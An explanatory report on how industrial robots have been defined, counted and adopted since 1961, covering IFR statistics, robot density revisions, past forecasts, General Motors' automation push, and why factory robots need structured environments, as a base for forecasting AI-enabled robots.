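# The spread of industrial robots since 1961 and what it implies for AI-enabled robots

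## What counts as an industrial robot and how robots are counted

An industrial robot is a machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves parts or tools automatically and that its owner can reprogram for new work. Carmakers use them to weld and paint car bodies, and electronics makers use smaller ones to pick up and place components. The first went on sale in 1961. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's world association, reported in September 2026 that about five million were at work in the world's factories by the end of 2025 (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*). Most of them repeat one task in a structured environment, which is a workplace designed so that parts arrive at known places and times.

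Engineers are now building AI-enabled robots, which learn to perceive or move from data and so can handle situations nobody programmed them for. To forecast how fast these will spread, we can start with how fast earlier industrial robots spread. The counts that record this depend on how "industrial robot" is defined, what robot makers choose to report, and a guess about how long a robot lasts.

### The definition, part by part

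The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in its standard 8373, defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three programmable axes, either fixed in place or mobile, for use in industrial automation. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) follows the standard with some departures, which Müller (2025) sets out in *World Robotics 2025*, the federation's statistical yearbook.

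*Automatically controlled* means that the machine runs a stored task program. ISO calls an arm that a person steers with a joystick a "robotic device," and the IFR does not count it as an industrial robot.

*Reprogrammable* means that a user can change the machine's motions without altering the hardware. *Multipurpose* means that a user can adapt the machine to a different application, including through physical changes such as replacing a welding gun with a gripper. *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2021), a survey of the IFR's data, explains that elevators, conveyors and knitting machines do not meet these criteria. A computer-controlled milling machine comes closer because it is reprogrammable and may have five axes, but it only cuts material, so it counts as a machine tool.

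A *manipulator* is a chain of segments that turn or slide relative to one another, and an *axis* is one direction of such motion. A pusher that slides back and forth has one axis, too few to qualify as an industrial robot. The gripper or tool at the end is not part of the manipulator, so the IFR counts only the bare arm. To do useful work, the arm must be part of a robot cell, which also includes the tool, fixtures, feeders, sensors, controls and safety guarding. The cell also needs system integration, the engineering that makes it perform a particular task. The unit counts exclude this other equipment and the integration work.

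The IFR also excludes "dedicated" robots, which are controlled by a larger machine and serve only that machine. Müller's examples include loaders built into machine tools, equipment that assembles printed circuit boards, and automated storage and retrieval systems. The IFR does count the robots that move silicon wafers in chip plants, because they have their own control system. The robot statistics therefore omit a good deal of factory automation. Jurkat and colleagues advise readers to treat the count as a proxy for automation in general.

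Wheeled robots that carry goods around a warehouse or factory usually have fewer than three axes and no means of handling objects. The IFR classes them as service robots, which ISO defines as robots that perform useful tasks for people or equipment. If a manufacturer mounts an arm on a wheeled base, the arm goes into the industrial statistics and the base into the service statistics. An industrial robot arm that mixes drinks in a bar or assists in surgery appears in both. Collaborative robots, which limit their force and speed so that people can work beside them, count as ordinary industrial robots.

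### Who reports, and what they report

Robot makers tell the IFR how many units they installed, by country, industry and application. National associations supply their own totals, which the federation uses to check the makers' figures and fill gaps. Suppliers that belong to the IFR must report, while others do so voluntarily. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe began collecting these statistics in 1973, and the IFR's statistical department took over between 2003 and 2005. Jurkat and colleagues estimate that the data cover more than 90% of the world market. They add that the federation collects the data to inform its members about the market, which is why theDATA are much more detailed for the car and electronics industries than for others.

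Two rules limit the detail in robot counts. For legal reasons, China's robot association can report only on its own members. To protect company secrets, the International Federation of Robotics withholds any figure based on fewer than four non-zero observations and moves those robots into an "unspecified" class. As a result, a small industry in a small country can seem to stop buying robots one year and start again the next.

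The main indicator is annual installations, the number of new robots that users put to work in a year. Suppliers often know only what they shipped, so the IFR accepts shipments as second best. Suppose a producer ships an arm in November to an integrator in Germany, who builds it into a welding cell and delivers the cell to a Hungarian plant in March. Shipment data count the robot in Germany in the year it was shipped, although it was installed in Hungary the following year. Müller considers the risk of such errors small when a factory buys directly from the producer and much larger when the robot passes through an integrator or a reseller, because the producer may never learn where it ended up. These errors matter little for the world total but can matter for a small country, and they carry over into every figure calculated from installations.

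### From installations to the operational stock

Nobody goes round factories counting the robots in use. Japan's robot association reports a stock for Japan; for other countries the IFR estimates it by assuming that every robot works for exactly 12 years and then vanishes. If I(t) is the number of installations in year t, the operational stock at the end of that year is

S(t) = I(t) + I(t−1) + … + I(t−11)

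A country that installs 1,000 robots every year has a stock of 12,000 after 12 years. In the thirteenth year, 1,000 new robots enter the count and the first 1,000 leave it, so the stock stays the same. Robots leave the world total in the same way. The world stock was 4,663,773 at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025). It grew by 9%, or about 420,000, in 2025, although factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year. The difference of about 180,000 is the robots installed in 2013, which the formula removed whether or not they were still in use.

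The assumed life of 12 years affects the stock estimate a good deal. The next table shows the stock under three assumed lives, first for a flat market and then for one that has grown 10% a year to 1,000 installations in the latest year.

| Assumed service life | Flat market, 1,000 a year | Market growing 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 8,000 | 5,868 |
| 12 years | 12,000 | 7,495 |
| 15 years | 15,000 | 8,367 |

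Raising the assumed service life from 12 to 15 years adds 25% to the stock in the flat market but only 12% in the growing one, where most robots are young. The increase can be larger in real markets. At the end of 2004, the estimated world stock was about 848,000 robots with a 12-year life and about 1,120,000 with a 15-year life, an increase of 32%. This suggests that installations were unusually high from 1990 to 1992, the three extra years included in the longer estimate.

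Estimates of how long a robot lasts vary. Müller reports that a pilot study with major manufacturers in 2000 suggested a service life closer to 15 years. Tax schedules use shorter lives, five years in the United States and five or six in Germany, but owners often refurbish robots and keep them long after they have been written off. Müller expects the new low-cost robots to last less than five years. In South Korea, *40만대 로봇, 수명 다하면 어디로?* (설, 2026), a news report on what becomes of old robots, assumes replacement after seven to ten years but says no one can check, because the country's waste statistics have no category for scrapped robots. The IFR's estimate of the stock could therefore be too high or too low, and the error could change if cheap machines take a growing share of sales. Growth rates are more reliable than levels because the IFR applies the same rule every year.

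In a flat market, the rule would remove one robot in twelve, or 8.3%, from the stock each year. In a growing market the rate is lower, because the robots being removed date from a time when fewer were sold. Jurkat and colleagues worked back from the published stocks and found losses averaging between 4% and 7% a year from 1993 to 2019.

### Density, and the breaks in the series

Robot density is the number of industrial robots in operation per 10,000 people employed in manufacturing, which makes it possible to compare large and small countries. According to Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1,000 employees* (2026), the employment figures come from the OECD, the International Labour Organization, Eurostat and national statistics offices. Our World in Data divides by 1,000 employees, so its numbers are a tenth of the IFR's. Density can change because the number of robots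 or workers changes, or because a statistics office revises its estimate of the workforce. Some of the largest recent changes seem to come from such revisions.

China is the clearest example of how updated labour data can change reported robot density. In November 2024, the International Federation of Robotics reported in *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density* that the country had 470 robots per 10,000 employees in 2023. In April 2026, the federation reported a density of 166 for 2024 in *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*, using updated labour data from China's National Bureau of Statistics. It described this as a 17% increase on the year before, which implies a revised 2023 figure of about 142.

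The revision appears to have more than tripled the manufacturing workforce used to calculate China's robot density. China had roughly 1.75 million robots at the end of 2023, so a density of 470 implies about 37 million manufacturing employees. A year later it had about 2.03 million robots, and a density of 166 implies about 122 million employees. *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026) collected reactions from the industry. Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International welcomed what appeared to be better data and said that people would have to rethink how they see China as a robot power.

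China is so large that revising its workforce figure also changes the regional and world averages. The International Federation of Robotics (2024) had put Asia's density for 2023 at 182; the figure for 2024 was 131. The world average for 2024 was 132, but would have been near 174 with the old Chinese workforce figure. For 2025, *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania*, a report in the Spanish trade publication Interempresas on the federation's November 2026 release, gives 152 for the world and 193 for China, whose figure now uses employment data from the National Economic Census. The world figure rose 15% from 2024, more than the figures for Asia, North America or the European Union, so the employment data have probably changed again. A chart that joins densities from successive releases will therefore show some falls and jumps that result from revised employment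 data rather than from changes in factories.

South Korea had 1,012 robots per 10,000 employees in 2022, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robotics Race* (2024). The reported figure was the same for 2023, then rose to 1,220 for 2024 and fell to 1,066 for 2025. The federation's releases do not explain the swing, but growth in the robot stock cannot account for the 2024 rise. Korea had about 392,000 robots at the end of 2024, including 30,600 installed that year. Even if no old robots had been removed from the count, the stock could have grown by no more than 8.5%, while density rose by 21%. The employment figure used to calculate density must therefore have fallen by at least a tenth.

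The same reasoning applies in reverse to the drop in 2025. For robots alone to lower density by 13%, nearly 80,000 would have had to leave the count in one year, while annual installations have stayed around 31,000 since 2019. A density of 1,220 implies about 3.2 million manufacturing employees, and a density of 1,066, with a stock of around 400,000 robots, implies about 3.75 million. Korean industry is very unlikely to have hired half a million people in a year of flat robot sales. By far the most likely explanation is that the employment data were revised or came from a different source, and Müller warns that such data arrive late and are often preliminary or estimated. The IFR's statement in April 2026 that Korean density had grown by an average of 7% a year since 2019 therefore depended heavily on a final-year figure that did not last.

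Older series of robot counts have breaks. Through 2000, Japan's totals included simpler machines that other countries left out. The definitions were aligned in 2001, so Japan's figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Japan used so many robots at the time that the world totals have the same break. North American data from before 2004 cover only members of the regional trade association, and separate figures for the United States, Canada and Mexico begin after 2010.

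### Growth, ceilings and base rates

Doubling time is the number of years a quantity takes to double at a given growth rate. For a yearly growth rate g, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + g), or about eight years at 9% and just under four at 20%. It is useful for comparing the growth of technologies of very different sizes, but the growth rate may not last.

It seldom does. The path of a technology's adoption over time, its diffusion curve, is often S-shaped: slow at first, then steep, then flat as the remaining users run out. The usual formula is the logistic curve,

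N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

where N(t) is the number of adopters in year t, K the ceiling, r the speed and t0 the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling. Imagine a machine that 1,000 factories could use, with r = 0.2 and t0 = 20. Early on the number of users doubles about every three and a half years. Now imagine a second machine with the same speed and the same number of users in year 0, but with 10,000 possible users, which moves t0 to about 31.6.

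| Year | Users, ceiling of 1,000 | Users, ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 10 | 119 | 131 |
| 20 | 500 | 896 |
| 30 | 881 | 4,209 |
| 40 | 982 | 8,430 |

After ten years the two machines differ by only 12 users, a gap that a change of definition or a late revision could easily hide. By year 40 one has more than eight times as many users as the other. Early data provide some information about r but almost none about K, so a forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from other evidence, such as a study of which tasks the machine can do. Robot stocks add a complication because a factory that has adopted robots can keep buying more. The share of factories using robots can't exceed 100%, but the stock has no such natural ceiling.

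A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases, which are called the reference class. Forecasters start from the base rate and then consider what is special about the case at hand. If three of ten earlier factory machines reached half of their possible users within 20 years, the base rate for a new one is 30%. Someone who thinks the new machine has more in common with computers than with machine tools would choose a different reference class and might start from a very different number. Using the IFR's definition of "industrial robots" settles part of that choice, because it includes five million arms but excludes the wheeled machines that carry shelves around a warehouse.

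## Growth of the world's robot stock since 1961, and what forecasters expected

General Motors put the first industrial robot to work in 1961 at a plant in New Jersey, where it unloaded hot metal parts from a die-casting machine. The robot was a Unimate from Unimation, the Connecticut company that Joseph Engelberger had founded to make robots. It worked for 100,000 hours before going to the Smithsonian Institution, according to the Associated Press's *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991).

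Few other factories wanted a robot. Unimation had sold no more than thirty by 1964, according to The New York Review of Books, and the earliest robots cost $40,000 to $100,000 each. Mass producers were usually better off with machines designed for a single job. These tended to cost even more upfront, but they worked faster and cost less per part over millions of parts.

### The first 100,000 robots

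Sales picked up in Japan. Kawasaki took a licence from Unimation in October 1968 and finished its first robot the next year. Kawasaki Robotics' *50th Anniversary*, a company history, gives the price as 12 million yen, or 33 years of a new graduate's starting salary. Carmakers bought the robot because they could not find enough welders, and Kawasaki claims it could do the work of ten experienced welders on each of two shifts. Even so, the company took nine years to sell its first 500 robots, partly because factories cut investment after the 1973 oil crisis, and then two years to sell the next 500.

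To compare countries, Tani (1987), in *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration*, took the simpler machines out of Japan's figures. On that basis, Japan had 1,000 robots in 1974 and the United States had 1,200. By 1985, Japan had 93,000 and the United States had 20,000. Japan, the United States and five western European countries together had about 2,600 robots in 1974 and 98,000 in 1984, so the total grew by 44% a year, doubling every 1.9 years.

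Tani also found that robot density was rising at about the same rate in six large economies. He fitted a single line to the logarithm of density, allowing each country its own delay behind Japan, and the slope corresponds to growth of 47% a year. The United States was 4.3 years behind Japan, West Germany 4.9 and Britain 7.5. The countries seemed to be following the same curve from different starting dates.

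### Sales after 1990

Worldwide sales reached about 80,000 in 1990 and then stopped growing for most of a decade. The next table shows sales from peak to trough. The figures up to 2001 come from *2001 was a record year for robot investment in Europe* (2003), a summary of a United Nations survey. Those for 2002 and 2004 come from *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005), published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (the 2002 figure is calculated from the growth rate it gives for 2003). Later figures are the IFR's counts.

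| Year | New robots worldwide | Change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 80,000 | |
| 1993 | 53,000 | −34% |
| 1997 | 82,000 | +55% |
| 1998 | 69,000 | −16% |
| 2000 | 99,000 | +43% |
| 2002 | 68,500 | −31% |
| 2004 | 95,000 | +39% |
| 2008 | 113,000 | +19% |
| 2009 | 60,000 | −47% |
| 2022 | 553,000 | ninefold |
| 2024 | 542,000 | −2% |
| 2025 | just over 600,000 | +11% |

The 1990 peak was largely Japanese. *Robots and use in Japanese Industry* (Kahaner, 1991) attributes the boom mainly to a labour shortage, heavy investment by industry and government policy. Japan then went into a long slump, and its robot supply fell from 60,000 robots in 1990 to under 30,000 in 1994 (*UN World Robot Statistics 1999*, 2000). In 1998, after the Asian financial crisis, sales fell by 21% in Japan and 75% in South Korea but rose by 16% in the rest of the world. In 2001 they fell by almost 40% in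 Japan and 17% in the United States but rose slightly in the European Union. Part of Japan's fall that year may reflect its switch to a narrower definition of robots. The 2009 drop, after the global financial crisis, was the deepest because every large market shrank at the same time.

Robot sales swing much more than the economy does because robots are capital goods, and a factory that already has some can put off buying more. For example, an industry that has 1,000 robots and replaces 50 a year must buy 150 to increase its stock by 10% in a year. If demand weakens and managers decide to expand the stock by only 5%, they buy 100, a third fewer, although the stock is still growing. If they decide not to expand at all, they buy only the 50 replacements, and sales fall by two thirds.

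The car industry adds to the swings in robot orders because it buys in large batches when it retools for new models. In the first half of 1999, orders from vehicle makers doubled worldwide and more than tripled in North America. Orders from parts makers and from all other industries each rose by just under 10%.

### How fast the stock has grown

The operational stock is much steadier than sales, since each year's purchases are a small part of it. It still went through distinct phases.

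| Period | Robots in use, start and end | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1984 (seven countries) | 2,600 to 98,000 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1998–2003 (world) | 720,000 to 800,000 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 2004–2019 (world) | 848,000 to 2.7 million | 8.0% | 9.0 years |
| 2019–2025 (world) | 2.7 million to 5 million | 11% | 6.7 years |

The table has a gap between 1984 and 1998 because the United Nations, unlike Tani, counted Japan's simpler machines. Joining the two series would overstate growth, at 15% a year, because the later figure uses a wider definition and covers more countries.

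The world's robot stock nearly stopped growing around 2000, mostly because of Japan. Japan held more than half of the world's robots in 1998 and was scrapping those from its boom years faster than it bought new ones. Outside Japan and South Korea, the stock grew by about 7.5% a year from 2001 to 2004, close to the world rate over the next 15 years. China has contributed most to the recent acceleration.

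The world stock grew by 8.8% a year from 2004 to 2025, doubling about every eight years. The International Federation of Robotics noted in 2026 that the stock had more than doubled in the previous seven years. If one growth rate is needed for industrial robots as a mature product, 8.8% is a good starting point. It is less than a fifth of the rate in the early 1980s, when forecasters made their boldest predictions.

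### What forecasters in the early 1980s expected for 1990

In 1982, when the United States had about 7,000 robots, American magazines were full of predictions of a robot revolution. In *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, Hunt and Hunt (1983) collected the forecasts taken seriously in the industry and added their own.

| Forecaster | US robots in use in 1990 | US sales in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
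| Hunt and Hunt, W. E. Upjohn Institute | 50,000–100,000 | |
| Robot Institute of America, the trade association | 75,000–100,000 | |
| Paul Aron, Daiwa Securities | 94,000–95,000 | 21,575 |
| Laura Conigliaro, investment analyst | 122,000 | 31,350 |
| University of Michigan Delphi survey | 150,000 | 33,333 |
| Joseph Engelberger, Unimation | 150,000 | 40,000 |

A Delphi survey puts the same questions to a panel of experts in several rounds, so that their answers converge. The Michigan panel had between 36 and 60 members, most of them from companies that used robots. Wilder claims in the press dismayed the robot makers on the panel. Two writers had predicted 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990, which Hunt and Hunt pointed out was more than all the engineering and science technicians then working in the country.

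The Associated Press, drawing on the trade association's statistics, reported in September 1991 that the United States had about 37,000 robots, so the count at the end of 1990 was probably a little lower. Hunt and Hunt's lowest number was therefore about a third too high, and Engelberger's was four times too high. WardsAuto reported 53,000 robots in late 1994, and Assembly, a trade magazine, reported some 158,000 after the record sales of 2005. The forecasts of 150,000 were therefore about 15 years early. The United Nations' count, which drops robots after 12 years, was only 115,000 at the end of 2004.

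The sales forecasts were less accurate than the stock forecasts. American factories installed almost 38,500 robots in 2025, the third-highest number on record but still fewer than Engelberger thought possible for 1990.

Small differences in the assumed growth rate explain much of the range in the forecasts. Hunt and Hunt showed that 6,800 robots in 1982 would become 55,000 by 1990 if the stock grew by 30% a year, but 100,000 if it grew by 40%. Growth to the actual figure of 37,000 was about 24% a year. No one could have identified that rate from the early data, because the forecasts looked right at first. Tani's count of 20,000 for 1985 is above the 18,700 that growth of 40% would have produced. Growth fell only after 1985, to about 13% a year.

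There was better evidence to hand, and Hunt and Hunt had printed it. To put robots in perspective, they looked at two earlier machines. The number of digital computers in the United States had grown by about 25% a year from 1961 to 1979. Numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following a coded program, had grown by about 15% a year from 1965 to 1981, much more slowly than their promoters had expected. After 25 years they made up only 3% to 4% of metal-cutting machine tools. Here is what each rate gives for robots:

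| Growth per year from 6,800 robots in 1982 | US robots in 1990 |
|---|---|
| 15%, as for numerically controlled machine tools | 21,000 |
| 25%, as for computers | 41,000 |
| 30%, Hunt and Hunt's slower case | 55,000 |
| 40%, Hunt and Hunt's faster case | 100,000 |

The outcome fell between the figures for the two earlier machines and below all six forecasts. Hunt and Hunt remarked that such analogies do not prove anything, and based their forecast on the industries and tasks in which they expected robots to sell. Two cases are too few to generalize from with confidence, and their close fit may be luck. Still, a forecaster who had assumed that robots would spread about as fast as computers would have been off by only a tenth.

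Tani's common curve failed in the same way a few years later. He thought other countries could look at Japan to see where they would be in a few years. The curve implied that the United States would reach Japan's 1985 density, 7.5 robots per thousand manufacturing workers, around 1990. In 2004 the United States had 6.9, so its lag behind Japan had grown from four or five years to about twenty.

Demand weakened after 1985. Carmakers had bought robots for spot welding and painting, and they cut back once they had made those purchases and had trouble with their new plants. *Robots* (1987), a newsletter of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reported that US sales had levelled off in 1986 and that some observers expected a fall of up to 30% in 1987. It attributed the slowdown to carmakers' difficulties with the technology and to American robot makers, whose machines were too complex and needed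 frequent maintenance. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* added that American manufacturers, unlike those in Japan or Sweden, could still hire plenty of unskilled workers for less than a robot cost. Many of their factories also had old machinery that was hard to combine with robots.

Robert Ayres and Steven Miller of Carnegie Mellon University wrote in 1982 that robots could conceivably replace almost all machine operators in American manufacturing by 2025. They called this a theoretical possibility, and it did not happen.

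### General Motors' plan for 14,000 robots

General Motors (GM) was the largest buyer of robots in the American market and had the most ambitious plan. According to Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*, GM lost $763 million in 1980, its second annual loss in 72 years. Roger Smith, who became chairman in 1981, wanted to catch up with Japanese carmakers by automating. GM had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 5,000 in 1985, 10,000 in 1988 and 14,000 in 1990, or growth of 47% a year for a decade.

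Hunt and Hunt, who published GM's plan, noticed that much of it depended on work robots could not yet do. In 1980 nearly half of GM's robots were welders, and 17 did assembly. The company wanted 5,000 assembly robots by 1990, more than any other kind. It expected to install three quarters of them after 1985, by which time it hoped engineers would have solved the technical problems.

GM does not seem to have published its robot count for 1990, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. Land's *Robots unduly maligned* estimated in February 1988 that the whole car industry of the United States and Canada had 7,000 robots. GM alone had planned to have 10,000 in 1988. The estimate may describe a slightly earlier date, but GM was probably behind schedule.

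However, Tech Monitor reported in 1987 that GM made up 40% of the American robot market. If GM had bought 40% of the 20,600 robots that the trade association recorded as shipped from 1983 to 1986, it would have bought more than 8,000, which is impossible if the estimate for the whole industry is right. The share more likely refers to spending, or to a single year of heavy buying. The buying did not last. GMFanuc, the robot maker that GM owned jointly with the Japanese company Fanuc, lost $90 million in orders from carmakers, and its sales fell to a low of $103 million in 1987.

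GM opened its Hamtramck factory in Detroit in 1985 with 260 robots and 50 automated guided vehicles (driverless carriers that move parts or car bodies), according to the University of Texas at Austin's *GM's Plants*. The analyst Maryann Keller, cited in IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (1991), saw painting robots there spray each other. Technicians stopped the line for hours to find software faults, and computers sent wrong instructions, so cars received body parts meant for other models. The plant manager, Larry Tibbitts, recalled that output and efficiency improved when GM removed the equipment that did not work.

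By late 1986 GM was scaling back its automation plans. It had meant to build a new family of cars, known internally as the GM10s, without a moving assembly line. Guided vehicles would carry each car body between independent workstations, so that a faulty car could wait for repair without holding up the rest. Faults in the computers and guided vehicles took so long to fix that GM went back to an ordinary line, as The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported. Two of GM's newest and most automated plants employed more people and produced less per worker than many older plants run by its American competitors. The GM plant with the highest productivity and quality in the country was one it ran jointly with Toyota in Fremont, California, which used relatively little new technology.

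That comparison is the most telling because it sets GM's automated plants beside another plant making GM cars. *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, a Tuck School of Business case study, gives more dramatic numbers. In 1986 GM made 11.7 cars per employee, Ford 16.1 and Toyota 57.7. These figures need some care because GM made over two thirds of its own parts, and a company that buys more of its parts needs fewer employees per car. The case study also puts the cost of the automation programme at $40 to $45 billion, but the higher figure comes from GM's finance chief, who was speaking of everything the company had spent on its car business since 1980.

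The case study is more useful for explaining why the robots saved so little. GM cut its line workforce but had to hire more expensive technicians to keep the machines running. It also took on large fixed costs, which pay off only when a plant runs close to capacity, and some of the new plants ran at half capacity. GM had also bought the robots before its production process was steady enough for them. Robert Lutz, an executive who worked at all three big American carmakers, said that Toyota-style production started from each worker's time, cut out the waiting, and used automation only where necessary.

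### Forecasts since the 1990s

The United Nations and later the IFR have published forecasts for a few years ahead. These have been more accurate than the forecasts of the early 1980s, but they have missed badly when a recession came.

| Made in | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 97,000 sold in 2002 | 68,500 | 42% too high |
| 2000 | 892,000 in use in 2003 | 800,000 | 11% too high |
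| 2005 | 121,000 sold in 2008 | 113,000 | 7% too high |
| 2005 | 1.04 million in use in 2008 | 1.04 million | under 1% |
| 2025 | 575,000 sold in 2025 | just over 600,000 | 4% too low |

*World survey reports boom in robot investment* made its forecast in 2000, just before sales fell by 31% in two years. Japan's change of definition accounts for some of the forecast's error.

The 2005 forecast of the stock was much easier to make than Hunt and Hunt's, which helps explain why it looks so accurate. An error about future sales matters less when more of the forecast stock is already in use. Under the 12-year rule, about 57% of the robots that UNECE expected to be in use in 2008 were already at work in 2004, so the forecasters had to guess only the other 43%. In 1982 the United States had 7,000 robots, and a forecast of 50,000 to 150,000 for 1990 meant that factories had yet to buy between 86%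 and 95% of them. GM had only 2% of the robots it planned for.

UNECE was also lucky that its 2005 sales forecast ended in 2008. If it had extended its growth rate of 6.1% by one more year, it would have forecast 128,000 sales for 2009, more than twice the actual number. Its method cannot predict recessions. Jurkat and colleagues explain that a committee of robot suppliers is responsible for the IFR's forecasts. Suppliers know their order books and their customers' plans for new factories, which helps for a year or two, but they have no special knowledge of when the next slump will begin or end. In 2020, during the pandemic, IFR president Milton Guerry said that sales might not return to their earlier level until 2022 or 2023, as Automate UK reported. Sales passed 500,000 in 2021, a record at the time.

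The forecast for 2025 deserves less credit than its 4% error suggests. The Robot Report's *IFR* (2025) shows that the IFR published it in late September, when nearly three quarters of the year was over. The IFR expected sales to grow by 6%, but they grew by 11%.

In September 2026 the federation forecast 655,000 installations for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029. That is growth of a little under 8% a year from 2025, somewhat below the stock's average rate since 2004, so the forecast implies no great change in the market. The federation expects advances in artificial intelligence and machine vision to open up new uses, but lists them among several causes of steady growth, along with ageing populations and the relocation of factories. The 2026 figure is probably accurate to within several percent. The 2029 figure is a reasonable central guess if there is no recession, but a slump like those of 1991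 to 1993 or 2001 to 2002 would leave sales about a third below it.

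## Why factory robots stayed in structured environments

Spot welding was one of the first jobs that robots did well. *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (Ayres and Miller, 1981) attributes this in large part to the workplace. Robots were useful where engineers could remove "practically all of the variability and decision making" beforehand. A welding cell in a modern truck plant shows how engineers do this.

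### One job, from loading to inspection

Spot welding joins steel sheets by squeezing them between two copper electrodes and passing a current through them until the metal melts. Interactive Training Systems' *Roof Inr/Door Ring LH Asm (17 JPH)* (2023) sets out, second by second, how a cell would make an inner roof section and the frame around the left door of a Volvo truck cab. The cell has 212 seconds to make one of each, which takes 123 welds in all. The times are engineers' preliminary estimates, many of them from simulation.

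A worker does the first part of the job, taking 13 loose parts from bins and racks in each cycle and placing them in a fixture. The fixture is a frame with locating pins that fit holes in the parts, so each part can sit in only one position. Interactive Training Systems' *Geo Fixtures* describes another Volvo cell, where the worker then presses a bar, more pins slide into the parts, and clamps grip them. In the cell in the timing plan, a turntable swings the loaded fixture round to the robots. By then the worker has found the right parts, turned them the right way round and had a chance to reject a bent one.

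The robots weld at positions that someone has stored in advance. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984), a study for the US Congress, describes a welder teaching a robot at a factory that made shoemaking machinery. He used buttons on a hand-held panel to move the arm to each end of a seam, recorded both positions, and told the controller to weld a straight line between them. After he taught it about a dozen seams, the robot could weld every identical frame that he clamped in the same place. It had no sensor to find the seam, so if a frame had been half an inch out of position, the robot would have left a useless blob of metal where the joint should have been. It would also have tried to weld through any clamp in its way.

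Engineers now do much of this planning on a computer. The robot maker ABB describes checking that the welding gun can reach every spot before anyone builds the fixture. Timing needs the same care. The work in the Volvo plan came to 220 seconds, eight more than the cell had, because the worker was still loading roof parts.

Welding guns need regular maintenance because their electrodes grow blunt. Volvo Cars mills its electrodes after about 150 welds, according to Robotics and Automation News' *Volvo installs fast Festo spot-welding solution*. The busiest robot in the truck cell makes 53 welds per cycle, so at Volvo's interval its electrodes would need milling every ten minutes. ABB's cells also periodically check the tool's position and correct the stored value if the tool has shifted.

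Interlocks, which are rules in the control system that block one movement until another has finished, keep the machines from colliding or starting too soon. Some fixtures have inductive sensors that detect whether a metal part is present. In the truck cell, some of the tooling opens at a fixed point partway through the welding sequence, presumably to uncover spots that it had blocked.

Once a fixture has established where a part is, the plant tries to preserve that information. Interactive Training Systems lists 15 steps for a cell in which 25 robots make the underbody of a cab, including applying sealant, welding, attaching studs and measuring the result. Five of the robots only carry the assembly from one fixture or conveyor to the next.

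Near the end of the timing plan, a robot spends 54 seconds checking each roof section with a camera, which needs recalibrating after every fifth section. Because the check comes after welding, it can detect a misplaced part but cannot correct for it.

A robot needs only a different program to switch to another car model, but the equipment around it is harder to change. *Car body welding assembly system*, a US patent, describes an earlier line that had a separate set of side gates, the large frames that hold the body's sides, for each of three body styles. The line's automatic welding heads could make only the welds that all three styles shared, and people made the rest by hand. Robots could also make the welds that differed between styles, but the line still needed the gates.

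Robots have since taken over some of the gates' work too. ABB Review (2002) reported that robots could position parts to within a millimetre and so replace specialized equipment. ABB's *DESIGNED FOR MAIN BODY ASSEMBLY* advertises a framing system in which robots hold the body parts together during welding, which the company says makes model changes quicker. The parts' positions are then set in software instead of by steel frames, which makes them cheaper to change, but engineers still have to decide them in advance.

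### Repeatability, accuracy and touch

Repeatability is how closely an arm returns to the same point each time, while accuracy is how closely it reaches a new point given only the coordinates. Ayres and Miller put the repeatability of robots on sale in 1980 at 0.3 mm.

A robot might always stop 2 mm to the left of its programmed point, give or take 0.3 mm. If a worker taught it the position by steering the welding gun to the weld, the 2 mm error does no harm, because the same error was present during teaching. If the coordinates come from a drawing or a camera, every weld lands about 2 mm off. A robot can therefore repeat taught movements much more accurately than it can make new ones. Adding a camera does not by itself remove the need for a fixture to hold the part in place, because the camera's measurement error adds to the arm's error.

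Small errors in the joints add up along the arm, since each joint carries all those beyond it. The error at the tip is at most about

e = d₁δ₁ + d₂δ₂ + … + dₙδₙ

where d is a joint's distance from the tip and δ is the error in its angle, in radians. Take three joints that are 2.5 m, 1.5 m and 0.3 m from the tip, each off by a hundredth of a degree. They contribute 0.44 mm, 0.26 mm and 0.05 mm, or 0.75 mm if all the errors point the same way. The robot has no direct measurement of this. Its position sensors are in the motors that drive the joints, so they do not register an arm that bends under a heavy tool.

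People correct small position errors by touch. Someone who pushes a pin into a hole can feel it catch on the edge and shift it slightly. Ayres and Miller noted that a position error too small to measure easily can produce a large force, which is easy to measure. In 1981, however, the only touch sensors on commercial robots were on-off devices. A stiff arm without force sensing keeps pushing when the pin catches, so the fixture has to hold the part with the hole in exactly the right place.

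### Parts that tangle or bend

Ayres and Miller thought the deeper limitation was that someone had to specify a robot's task in complete detail. One example they give of work that is hard to specify this way is picking standard parts out of a bin, which people find trivially easy. The robot has to find one part among many overlapping ones, choose where to grip it, avoid the side of the bin, and detect whether it has also picked up a second part. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that cameras were of limited help at the time because the software handled ordinary changes in lighting, shape and texture poorly, and also had to work out a three-dimensional scene from a flat image.

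Fitting pieces of cloth together, another of Ayres and Miller's examples, is harder still. A few pins can fix the position of a whole steel panel because the panel keeps its shape. A sleeve held at two corners can still fold or stretch everywhere else, so a garment maker can't hold it in place the way the truck plant holds a panel. Whoever sews the sleeve has to keep the edges aligned as the fabric moves under the needle.

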